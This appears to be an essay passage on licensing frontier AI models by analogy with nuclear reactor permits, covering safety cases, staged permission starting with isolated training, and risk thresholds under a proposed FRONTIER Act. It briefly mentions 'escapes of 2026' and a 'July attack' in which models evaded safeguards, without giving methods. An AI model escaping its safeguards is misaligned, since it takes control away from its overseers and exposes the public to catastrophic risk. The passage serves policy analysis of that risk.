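Developers could probably show that weaker models are safe. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several ways to argue for a model's safety. The simplest is to argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, which a developer can support by showing that similar models fail at the necessary tasks. Once a model is capable enough to cause serious harm, the developer must argue instead that its safeguards would stop it or that it would not try. The escapes of 2026 weaken the argument about safeguards, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model would not try. The same licence could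 therefore amount to a ban on very capable models while remaining an ordinary condition for weaker ones.

A developer also has to make its case before the model exists. It can test smaller models and estimate what a larger one will do, but new abilities may appear sooner than it expects. American nuclear law handled a similar problem by requiring two approvals, a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Atomic Energy Commission issue a construction permit for the Fermi reactor near Detroit before some safety questions were settled, because the owner would have to settle them before operating it. In 1966, three years after the reactor started up, part of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

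A reactor without fuel is harmless, so regulators could wait until construction was finished. An AI model may be dangerous before its developer releases it, as the July attack showed, so a staged licence for AI would have to start earlier. The first permission might cover training on isolated computers, with tests at fixed points and a duty to stop if the model passed a set level of ability. The developer would then need separate permissions to use the model internally and to release it. The first safety case would only have to show that the training was secure, which is much easier than showing that the finished model will be safe in all circumstances.

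The regulator would also have to say how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act would have outside organizations judge the largest developers' precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that a model would produce $100 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected loss is

1/100 × $5 trillion = $50 billion,

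so the model would be acceptable. A reactor with a 1% chance of such an accident would never get a licence, because American nuclear law sets a minimum level of safety without regard to benefits. A developer could more easily satisfy the FRONTIER Act's test, but the public would bear a far larger risk.

If the standard were closer to the nuclear one, a developer of very capable AI might have to wait many years for a licence. The licensing requirement would still differ from the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, because a developer that found a convincing way to control its systems could apply. It would also differ from California's moratorium if the regulator published what it would accept as proof and had to decide each application by a deadline. Without those two conditions, the requirement could become a ban in practice, even though no legislator had voted for one.
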